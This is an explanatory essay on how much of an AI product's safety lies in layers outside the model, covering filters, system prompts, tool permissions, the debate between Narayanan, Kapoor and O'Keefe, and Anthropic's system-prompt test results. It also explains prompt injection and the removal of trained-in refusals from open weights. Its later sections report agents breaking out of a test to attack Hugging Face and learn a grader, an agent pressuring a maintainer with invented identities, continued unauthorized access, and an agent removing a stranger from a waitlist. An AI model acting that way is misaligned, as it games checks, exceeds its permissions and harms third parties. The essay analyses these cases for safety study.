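# How Much of an AI Product's Safety Lies Outside the Model

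## What surrounds the model in an AI product?

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a trained model and everything a company puts around it. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It has no login page, no list of banned users and no way to send an email. Companies add these things, along with filters, logs and contracts, and many of them are there at least partly for safety.

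Product names tend to hide the difference between a model and the system built around it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for policymakers, classes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and its ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. One model can also become two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with its September models, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

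OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says that model behavior alone cannot mitigate every risk. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to call a model safe apart from its product, but both sides need to know what the product's other parts are and what they do.

### The path of one request

Suppose a person asks an assistant with access to their email to find the landlord's last invoice and reply that payment will come on Friday. The person sees a single exchange, but the request goes through roughly eight stages. In practice, these don't always run one after another. Filters can run while the model is still writing, and an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) may repeat the middle stages many times.

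The first check happens at login, where software looks up the user's account, plan and record of past violations. It can refuse access, and it also determines which model and safeguards apply. For example, since November 9, Claude Mythos 5.2 has been open only to organizations that have passed one of Anthropic's verification programs (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The provider sets rules like this one, while an employer that buys accounts usually decides which of its staff get them. A login check offers little protection once somebody steals a password or key. According to Anthropic's September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some attempted misuse of AI models has involved credentials stolen from business customers.

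The product then puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one. It supplies recent facts, such as the names of current models, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic updates the text periodically, which doesn't require retraining the model. For current models, the company publishes only the version used in some chats without web search. A system prompt can't block anything itself, because it has an effect only through the model.

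An input filter checks the message itself, usually with a classifier, a separate program that labels text as allowed or not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common ways to build one. A company can instruct a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is simple to set up but slow and expensive across many messages. Or it can train a dedicated classifier, which takes more work to build but less computing power to run. The judgment can also draw on the earlier conversation and the user's past activity. But a filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many conversations or accounts.

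When a classifier flags a message, the product can refuse, end the session, or pass the request to another, usually less capable, model (a fallback). It can also let the message through with extra guidance. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes software that adds instructions to the system prompt in the middle of a conversation when a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. The provider chooses how sensitive the classifier is, and a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

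The invoice request now reaches the model, together with the system prompt and the conversation so far. The model may comply, decline or ask a question, depending on tendencies it acquired in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation or intent, or about the safeguards outside the model. Changing the model's learned tendencies takes further training, which the developer normally does. Some companies also attach probes to the model, which are small detectors that take little compute and check its internal activity for signs of, for example, deception or harmful content. A probe can sometimes flag a problem when the visible text looks harmless, but engineers generally have to retrain it for every new version of the model.

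To search the mailbox, the model needs a tool. It requests an action, such as searching a folder or sending text to an address, and tool permissions determine whether the ordinary software around it allows the action, refuses it or holds it until a person approves. The software can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with, for example, limited network access and only certain files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from action control, which covers what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them, so an assistant with permission to read the landlord's email needs separate permission to answer it.

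The company that builds the agent sets the outer limits on what it can do, an employer may narrow them, and sometimes the user makes the final decision. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. Anything the tool returns goes into the model as more text, and strangers may have written some of it. An email could contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against its user, an attack known as prompt injection.

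An output filter checks what the model has produced, so it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Some classifiers check an answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Simpler tools apply fixed rules, such as a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns in AI-written code. The provider controls its own filters, and a company that builds on the model can add more. In the invoice example, a filter that covers only the chat window runs too late to stop the email.

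Logging lets people connect events later, though it does not stop anything as it happens. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Claude Fable 5 model, reasoning that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so an instant check of a single exchange would not reveal it. The provider's terms and the customer's contract determine what the provider keeps and for how long. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests and responses. Anthropic has announced plans to phase in a middle option from autumn 2026, in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and Anthropic's automated systems check them for signs of serious misuse. Employers may also run their own controls, such as audit logs and software that detects sensitive data leaving the organization.

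Human review comes last and covers only a small part of the traffic. For example, the Frontier Model Forum reports that authorized Microsoft employees assess flagged content from the Azure OpenAI Service when the automated classifiers are not confident enough. People can be better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and they read conversations that users may have thought private. Under Anthropic's announced arrangement, flags go to the customer's own staff. A reviewer cannot take back an answer, but a review can lead to a warning or a closed account. Anthropic also uses flagged outputs to adjust system prompts and later training.

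### Three groups of safeguards

These parts differ in how much they rely on the model, and that gives a useful way to sort them.

Model-level safeguards are in the weights. Developers create them by removing dangerous material from the training data, by training the model on examples of good refusals, or by rewarding answers that human or AI raters prefer. Every copy of the weights has these safeguards unless someone removes them through further training. Other safeguards act on the model through instructions, mainly the system prompt. Account checks, classifiers, tool permissions, sandboxes, logs and human review act independently of the model. They would still work if the model ignored every instruction. For example, a banned user still couldn't log in, and the sandbox would still have no connection to the company's payroll.

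Safeguards vary in how independent they are of the model. A probe reads the model's internal activity, and a classifier may be a second copy of the model it checks, so the two could share a weakness. Some safeguards combine an independent part with one that relies on the model, as when an independent classifier triggers an extra instruction that the model must then follow.

Others classify safeguards differently. The Frontier Model Forum lists five types. Two change the model itself, by limiting its capabilities and shaping its behavior. Two more, detection and access control, operate outside the model. The fifth is help for external defenders, such as shared threat information. Bengio and colleagues group safeguards by whether they apply during training, at deployment or in monitoring after deployment. Neither scheme has a separate category for the system prompt, although it is the hardest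 part to classify.

Here, an outside safeguard means any protection that a company can add, change or remove without retraining the model. The system prompt qualifies, since an employee can rewrite it in an afternoon. But it works only if the model follows it, and the model learns to do that in training. OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by source. Rules from OpenAI that nobody else may override come first, and developers' instructions generally outrank users'. A tutoring company might use the system prompt to tell the model to give hints instead of full solutions. How well that rule holds up against an impatient student depends on how well the model has learned the ranking.

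OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the intended behavior. Training can lag behind the written rules, conflict with them, or fail to cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. The same system prompt can therefore be a firm safeguard on one model and a weak one on another, and a model upgrade can change its strength even if the prompt stays the same.

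### Four ways of reaching a model

A request passes through different combinations of these parts depending on how the person reaches the model. A consumer plan is a free or paid account that an individual holds under the company's consumer terms. With a business plan, an organization buys and administers the accounts under commercial terms. Both usually give access to a finished app. The API (application programming interface) lets developers send requests from their own software, such as an airline's booking assistant. The airline is then a deployer, a company that builds or runs a product on a model, whether or not it made the model. Some model developers also publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

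The table shows who typically supplies each part. Individual products vary.

| Part | Consumer plan | Business plan | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in safeguards | Present | Present | Present | Present, but removable |
| Account checks | Provider | Provider and employer | Provider for the developer; developer for its own users | Whoever runs the model, if anyone |
| System prompt | Provider | Provider, sometimes with the employer's additions | Developer | Whoever runs the model |
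| Input and output filters | Provider | Provider, sometimes employer | Provider, often developer too | Whoever runs the model, if anyone |
| Tool permissions | Provider and user | Provider, employer and user | Mostly developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Logs and human review | Provider | Provider, employer or both | Provider, developer or both | Whoever runs the model, if anyone |

Updates to the system prompt in Claude's apps do not apply to the API, so a developer who calls the same model has to write their own instructions. Some providers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers can alter the model's trained-in safeguards this way, but the provider still hosts the result and can screen the customer or the training data before fine-tuning begins.

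Developers lose more control when a model's weights can be downloaded. Anyone who deploys the model can add filters, permissions and logs as complete as any provider's, but no one has to. The safeguards trained into the model are also easier to remove because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, people who have the weights can retrain the model outside the original developer's oversight. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a corrected version.

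### Four kinds of harm

"Safety" in an AI product covers several different problems, and a part that helps with one may do nothing for another. Companies and researchers classify these problems differently. Anthropic, for instance, considers five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy. To compare the parts of a product, it is more useful to ask who causes the harm and who suffers it.

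In misuse, the user is the source of the danger and other people are the likely victims, as when someone seeks help with a weapon, a fraud or a break-in to a computer network. Account checks and classifiers apply directly to these cases. With harm to the user, the user is the one at risk, perhaps because a chatbot responds badly to talk of suicide or confidently gives false medical advice. Banning the account would make little sense there, and much depends on the model's reply. Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organization, on how its models should respond in such conversations, so that they neither refuse to engage nor misread what the person intends.

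Data leaks when it reaches someone who should not have it. An employee may paste a client's file into the wrong account, or an outsider may get into stored conversations. Logs help a provider detect misuse, but they also contain private material and so need protection themselves.

Damage by an agent occurs when a model with tools deletes files, spends money or enters systems when it shouldn't, either by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Tool permissions and sandboxes matter most for this kind of harm, since they limit what a mistaken or hijacked agent can reach. One event can also involve more than one kind of harm. For example, a hidden instruction in the landlord's email could lead the assistant to forward the tenant's bank statements, which would be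 both a harmful action by an agent and a data leak.

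## Can a model be safe on its own?

Much of the debate over this question goes back to *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that treating safety as something a model either has or lacks is a mistake in all but a few cases, because a safety question is meaningless without saying where and how the model will be used. Companies were treating safety this way when they spent heavily on testing models before release, as were policymakers who were looking for an amount of training computation above which a model would count as risky.

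### The argument from context

Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The text might mention only an urgent deadline for a work project, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is on the linked web page or in the attachment, and the person requesting the email doesn't have to show either to the model, so the model has to respond without knowing whether they are harmful. A developer who wants the model never to write a phishing email would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

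Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to turn away every bioengineer. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading framing later. Research they cite found that true but misleading content had 50 times the effect of false content in increasing vaccine hesitancy.

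Harm often depends on context that the model lacks and an attacker can withhold. A model that has to decide anyway will help some attackers and refuse some innocent users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Developers may be able to stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, but a phisher who asks for a polite reminder about a deadline hasn't broken any rule.

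One problem with giving the model more context is that users can lie about their purpose. A model with extensive access to someone's personal information might judge their intentions better, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such access would violate basic principles of computer security and make people less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor often use "outside" to mean outside the AI product altogether. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Their argument also counts against some of a product's own safeguards. An output filter that checks a finished phishing email has the same innocent-looking text to go on as the model that wrote it, so moving the decision to the filter gains nothing unless the filter has more information. They think reviewing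 whole accounts after the fact is more promising, since an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together and may be able to match them to a real attack. In 2024 they had little evidence of how well this worked, because developers published so little about it.

### The exceptions and O'Keefe's reply

The 2024 essay makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which a model can refuse to produce without knowing the context, because no context would make it acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor put memorized copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell who has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nude images, whereas refusing to write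 any email would be hard to justify.

That correction means we also have to consider how much people lose from a blanket refusal. When a model lacks the context to tell good requests from bad ones, refusing them all can still be the right policy if people lose little by it.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias or prompt injection. They agree that it makes sense to study the model itself when the concern is people relying too much on its legal or medical advice. That seems right, since wrong advice can harm the person who asked for it without anyone adding a malicious link.

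Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in the AI and law newsletter *Jural Networks*. O'Keefe accepts a number of the essay's points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or its setting. Finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule out either don't help.

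The two sides hardly differ on the clearest cases. Both support training a model to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. O'Keefe doesn't need the model to catch an ordinary email with a malicious link, since a defense at the system level or beyond could do that. The modest claim of "sometimes" is compatible with an essay that allows "a few exceptions". The two sides still disagree about how many cases fall in between, such as advanced biology, where a refusal would stop some attackers but also obstruct legitimate research.

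*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) helps with these middle cases by separating alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model may do even when someone is trying to get around them. A developer can impose such limits through the training data, through changes to the model's weights or internal activity, or through guardrails on the finished system. A hard limit needs no context, but it also restricts honest users. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the limit outside the weights and lifting it for vetted users, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Mythos.

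### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers in older industries have long assessed systems in the setting where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this tradition with the work of AI developers. It uses "downstream safety" for the safety of a system in its setting, and "upstream safety" for the safety of a general model before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Upstream questions include whether the model could evade human control or help someone make a bioweapon.

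They give the example of a humanoid robot, where the same machine poses different dangers and needs different precautions depending on where it works. In a care home it might work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to turn off its autonomy before they start work.

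Downstream analysis usually starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering drugs at the wrong rate. Engineers work out which faults could cause the hazard and design the system so that no single fault can cause it alone. They then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Upstream work relies more on measuring what a model can do, asking experts to find its weaknesses, and refining it in response.

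Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used, and a standard for car electronics provides for this. But McDermid and colleagues report from experience that it is difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that could be placed at a single wheel or on an axle, in several combinations. Covering all the possibilities was more complex than analyzing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

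The comparison extends the argument about context to accidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set aside. It also shows why a test score for a model alone is hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that attacks on models' safeguards had succeeded in tens of percent of tests, while a traditional safety target might be at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. How much this gap matters depends on what the system can do once a safeguard fails, which model tests largely leave out.

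Safety engineering calls for critical components to be highly reliable even when they have backups, so developers still need to work on the safety of the model itself. A backup is of little use if it fails in the same way and at the same time as the part it protects, which engineers call a common mode failure. Two models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations, so McDermid and colleagues are skeptical of proposals to use one AI to check another.

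They conclude that upstream safety contributes to downstream safety but also matters in its own right. They want model testing to identify general types of failure, which engineers could then check for in each setting. For example, AI often does worse when conditions differ from its training data, so the maker of a self-driving car could check whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to cause an unsafe maneuver. This is a proposal for research, and nobody has yet shown that it works for general-purpose models.

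### When the outside safeguards are missing

The advantage of trained-in safety is clearest when a model has no other safeguards, as can happen when a developer publishes its weights. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor co-authored, reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts about open models. It describes a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but it also calls the safety of the underlying model "crucial". Developers who use open models have to find and install their own filters, and the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together.

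When a model runs on someone else's hardware, the original provider's safeguards outside the model no longer apply. These include account review, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered easier than building safety into the model. They acknowledge this loss in their 2024 essay, where they list the ability to monitor requests as a notable potential advantage of closed models.

Trained-in refusals stay with the downloaded weights, at least at first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that people who favor acting on the model consider it the most efficient place to stop outputs that are harmful in themselves, though the paper finds many criticisms of this approach compelling. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) calls the "abliteration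 problem". So trained-in safety in open models probably does more to protect a careless deployer's customers than to stop a determined attacker, because the deployer has little reason to remove the refusals and the attacker has a strong one.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so restricting access cannot delay attackers for long. They would rather strengthen defenses further from the model, at the places where attacks happen. In biology, this could mean better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help wherever an attacker got their information. But it would also require governments to act, and they describe the policy response so far as underwhelming.

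Outside safeguards can be missing even at the company that built the model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Testers also turn safeguards off deliberately. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute disabled the provider's cybersecurity classifiers and gave agents internet access to measure their full abilities. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and kept going after the harmful code was discovered.

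### What changes with agents

The phishing argument assumes that the model sees only part of the scheme, which is less true of agents. A model that only drafts an email cannot see the page behind the link, but an agent that builds the page, writes the email and sends it can see the whole scheme, and a well-trained one could refuse. The argument still holds when attackers do the harmful part themselves.

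In some of the most serious incidents of 2026, no user had asked for the harm, so they weren't cases of misuse. The largest began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. As Lu and Bengio recount, agents exploited a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages, reached the public internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. Beforehand, one agent wrote in its reasoning that such an attack was "outside intended scope", then gave other agents' participation as a reason to continue.

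Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the Hugging Face break-in as primarily a security failure. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But they now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. In 2024 they judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk, at least in finding software flaws, but they now call AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk.

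The admission about precautions most damages their original position, because an outside safeguard protects nobody until someone installs it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster AI progress, goes further and rejects the idea that control can be enough without alignment.

The three incidents that Anthropic reported provide some direct evidence on the value of a model's own judgment. The agents had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. According to Lu and Bengio, an older Claude model carried on after recognizing that its target was probably real. In another incident, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The isolation had failed in both cases, so the model's response was the remaining protection. Two incidents are too few to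 establish how reliable the newer model is, but they show that differences between models can matter when an outside safeguard fails.

The same issue arose when an Australian user who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move them up. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. The user immediately asked it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. A check in the gym's software would have prevented this, but the people who built the agent didn't control that software. If they had anticipated the problem, they could have required the agent to get approval for every cancellation.

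This makes downstream analysis difficult, because a general-purpose agent has no single setting for engineers to examine in advance. It also strengthens O'Keefe's case for working on the model. O'Keefe has since co-written a 2025 paper on designing AI agents that obey the law. Lu and Bengio want both better-aligned models and separate controls that check an agent's authority and the likely consequences before it takes an important action. In the gym case, such a control would have had to recognize that someone else held the first place in line.

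## How much does the same model's behavior change with the product around it?

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested them with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer app. On some subjects, the prompt made a large difference. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the claude.ai prompt. In conversations about elections, the prompt made no measurable difference.

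These results are for the previous generation of models. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards.

### How the test worked

Anthropic tested the finished model both through the bare API, with no system prompt or other product instructions, and through claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the system prompt consumers would get at launch. Both tests left out Anthropic's other production safeguards, such as real-time probes and later monitoring, so the misuse filters that separate Fable from Mythos did not affect the results. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the system prompt.

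Some tests were single messages, which covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. An answer counted as harmless if it did not help with the harm requested. Other tests were whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts described a character's goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the user's messages as that character. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so 90% on elections is not necessarily better than 84% on child safety.

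The table gives the share of harmless answers or appropriate conversations, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points.

| Test | Bare API | claude.ai | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 91% |
| Single risky requests, disordered eating | 95.69% (±0.96) | 99.43% (±0.36) | 87% |
| Conversations, child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% | 100% |
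| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) | 85% |
| Conversations, elections | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) | No clear change |

The last column is there because success rates near 100% are hard to compare by eye. A rise from 94.67% to 99.53% looks minor, but it means that failures fell from 5.33% of requests to 0.47%. The share of failures removed is calculated as follows:

share of failures removed = 1 − (failure rate with the safeguard ÷ failure rate without it)

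The system prompt removed about 91% of the failures on single harmful requests (1 − 0.47/5.33). In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it cut failures from 40% to 6%, an 85% reduction.

By this measure, the prompt did slightly better on single requests than on self-harm conversations. But it prevented 34 failures per 100 conversations, compared with about five per 100 single requests, and the conversations still had a higher failure rate afterward (6% against 0.47%). The measure is useful for comparing safeguards on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how much danger there was to begin with or how much is left.

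### How certain the differences are

The margins of error matter most for the conversation tests. If the model actually handled 74% of self-harm conversations appropriately on the bare API, the top of that range, and 87% on claude.ai, the bottom of that range, the system prompt would have removed only half of the failures. That combination is unlikely, but it shows that the 85% is rough. The same calculation for single harmful requests gives a much narrower range, from about 88% to 94%.

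The evidence for the self-harm effect is stronger, because Anthropic reported the same pair of tests for three other models. Claude Opus 5 went from 69% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 63% to 90%, and Claude Fable 5 from 58% to 100%. Child safety also improved in all four models, by 8 to 16 points.

The perfect score on child safety does not show that failures never happen. For example, a model that failed in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure.

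On elections, the change from 90% to 88% is well inside the margins of error. The other three models moved by +5, 0 and −4 points, which looks like chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like their successors, were one model released with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic listed bare API scores of 88% and 93% for them on election conversations. As far as the published description goes, these were two runs of the same test on the same model, so the 5-point gap suggests how much scores can vary by chance. It is larger than the gap between the two setups of Fable 5.1.

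### Where the system prompt helped

On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the model had little room to improve, since it already gave harmless answers 99.30% of the time on the bare API and every time on claude.ai. The weakness appeared only in longer conversations. Across several subjects, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat easier to persuade than its predecessor when the user gave a respectable-sounding reason, such as an academic exercise.

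A system prompt stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, which may be part of why it helps more there. But the self-harm result is probably also due to Anthropic writing instructions for the specific faults it had found. On the bare API, the model tended to acknowledge that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, and it sometimes agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. It still discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support in these replies, but Anthropic considered the statements undesirable. Before launch, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. Anthropic says this partly fixed the problem.

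If Anthropic used the same conversations to decide what to write and to test the result, the improvement behind the 94% score could be smaller for users whose conversations go differently. The published results aren't enough to tell.

For users who show signs of disordered eating, the prompt instructs the model to avoid precise diet figures and to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of an older line that has closed. Details like phone numbers belong outside the weights, because the old number presumably appears on many web pages in the training data, and an employee can correct it in the prompt in a minute.

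Anthropic has also used the prompt to make up for weaknesses in its training. In June 2026 it reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this. The weakness seems to have stayed in the weights, since the bare API score for these conversations was 58% for Fable 5 and 60% for Fable 5.1, a difference far too small to count as progress. Answers about illegal drugs are another recurring weakness. They account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the bare API, and Anthropic had seen the problem in earlier models too. Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, also scored slightly below Opus 5 on single harmful requests, again mainly because of illegal substances.

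Changing the prompt is a sensible way to handle a fault found shortly before a launch, but the fix doesn't apply to the API. A company building a companion app on the API gets the model that scored 60%, plus whatever instructions the company writes. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress.

### What the system prompt costs

A prompt that makes a model more careful can also make it refuse requests it should answer. Anthropic measured this with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, drawn from the same 16 policy areas. Fable 5.1 refused none of them on the bare API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The refusal rate also rose for the other three models, with the largest increase for Sonnet 5, from 0.59% to 1.54%.

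The prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and causes about three needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If these test rates held in real use, needless refusals would outnumber prevented harmful answers whenever fewer than about one in 15 requests on sensitive subjects was harmful, and the true share is probably well below that. The prompt may still be worth using, because a person who gets a needless refusal can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while some harmful answers do lasting damage.

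The refusal rate may also understate what users lose, because it counts only cases where the model declined to engage, not vaguer or less complete answers. This matters particularly for the drug questions. In one of them, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly, so it counted many answers like this as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Some people who work with drug users would consider this safety information valuable. When the system prompt removes it, the harmless response rate goes up, but the refusal rate does not reflect the loss.

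### The same product around different models

The claude.ai setup helped some models more than others. On single harmful requests, it removed 91% of failures for Fable 5.1, 85% for Fable 5, 76% for Sonnet 5 and 60% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 result is consistent with Anthropic's finding, reported in July, that the prompt's safety instructions improved that model's handling of harmful requests.

A model's behavior changes enough with the product around it to alter how models rank on safety. On the bare API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest share of harmless answers of the four models, at 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was nearly tied for the highest share, and Opus 5 had the lowest, at 98.54%.

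There are at least two possible explanations. Fable 5.1 may be better at following safety instructions, in which case some of the credit belongs to its training, or its version of the prompt may contain better instructions. A tester would have to run each model with each version of the prompt to separate the two.

A system prompt can also hide a difference between models. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness checks whether a model treats paired requests from opposing sides with similar depth and quality. On the bare API, the 5.1 model scored 98.3% and its predecessor 94.9%. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly, the two scored about the same. A user of the app would hardly notice the difference the newer training made, but a developer who wrote no such instruction might.

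System prompts can also make a model's behavior worse. The 5.1 model complied more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to say things it knew were false but judged to do little harm. A careful company can more easily make a model safe if the model follows instructions closely, but the same tendency lets a careless or dishonest company make it less safe. Some products built on the API could therefore behave worse than the model does when tested with no instructions.

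### What the comparison leaves out

Neither setup is quite what a customer gets. claude.ai has the probes and monitoring as well as the system prompt, so it should do somewhat better than these scores. The API should too, because Anthropic also applies safeguards there in production. Anthropic reports that the safeguards helped reduce the model's weaknesses in several kinds of conversation, but gives no separate figure for how much. Few companies would give customers a model with no system prompt. A bank's assistant might have a long one that never mentions self-harm, and we can't tell from the two columns how it would respond to a customer in crisis.

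All the figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It wrote the test cases, the marking schemes and the system prompt, and one of its models played the users. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic published the 60% along with the 94%, which a company trying only to look good would not have done. But outsiders would probably choose different conversations, and real people in distress may not write like a model playing a part. Anthropic also updates its tests regularly, so scores from different system cards are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

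### When the product changes which model answers

Some products also send certain requests to a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected people testing Fable 5. When a filter flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it automatically. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored.

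When the security company Gray Swan tested how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection, the filters sent 23% of runs to Opus 4.8, including about half of the coding runs. Those scenarios simulated attacks, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Still, the filters catch some harmless work. The blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards act on unrelated tasks.

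The fallback complicates any claim about what "the same model" does in two products, because in one of them some answers come from a different model with its own training and faults.

### Why one percentage can't divide the credit

How much each safeguard adds to a product's safety depends on which others are already there, so even with perfect measurements we could not attribute, for example, 60% of the safety to the model and 40% to everything else.

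Suppose a product has two protections, safety training and an outside filter, and testers can remove either one. The invented numbers in the table show how often an attempt to cause harm succeeds.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 100% | 20% |
| With safety training | 10% | 2% |

If we count the filter first, it reduces successful harm from 100% to 20%, a drop of 80 percentage points. If we count the training first, harm has already fallen to 10%, and the same filter reduces it to 2%, a drop of only 8 points. Likewise, the training is worth 90 points if we count it first and 18 if we count it second.

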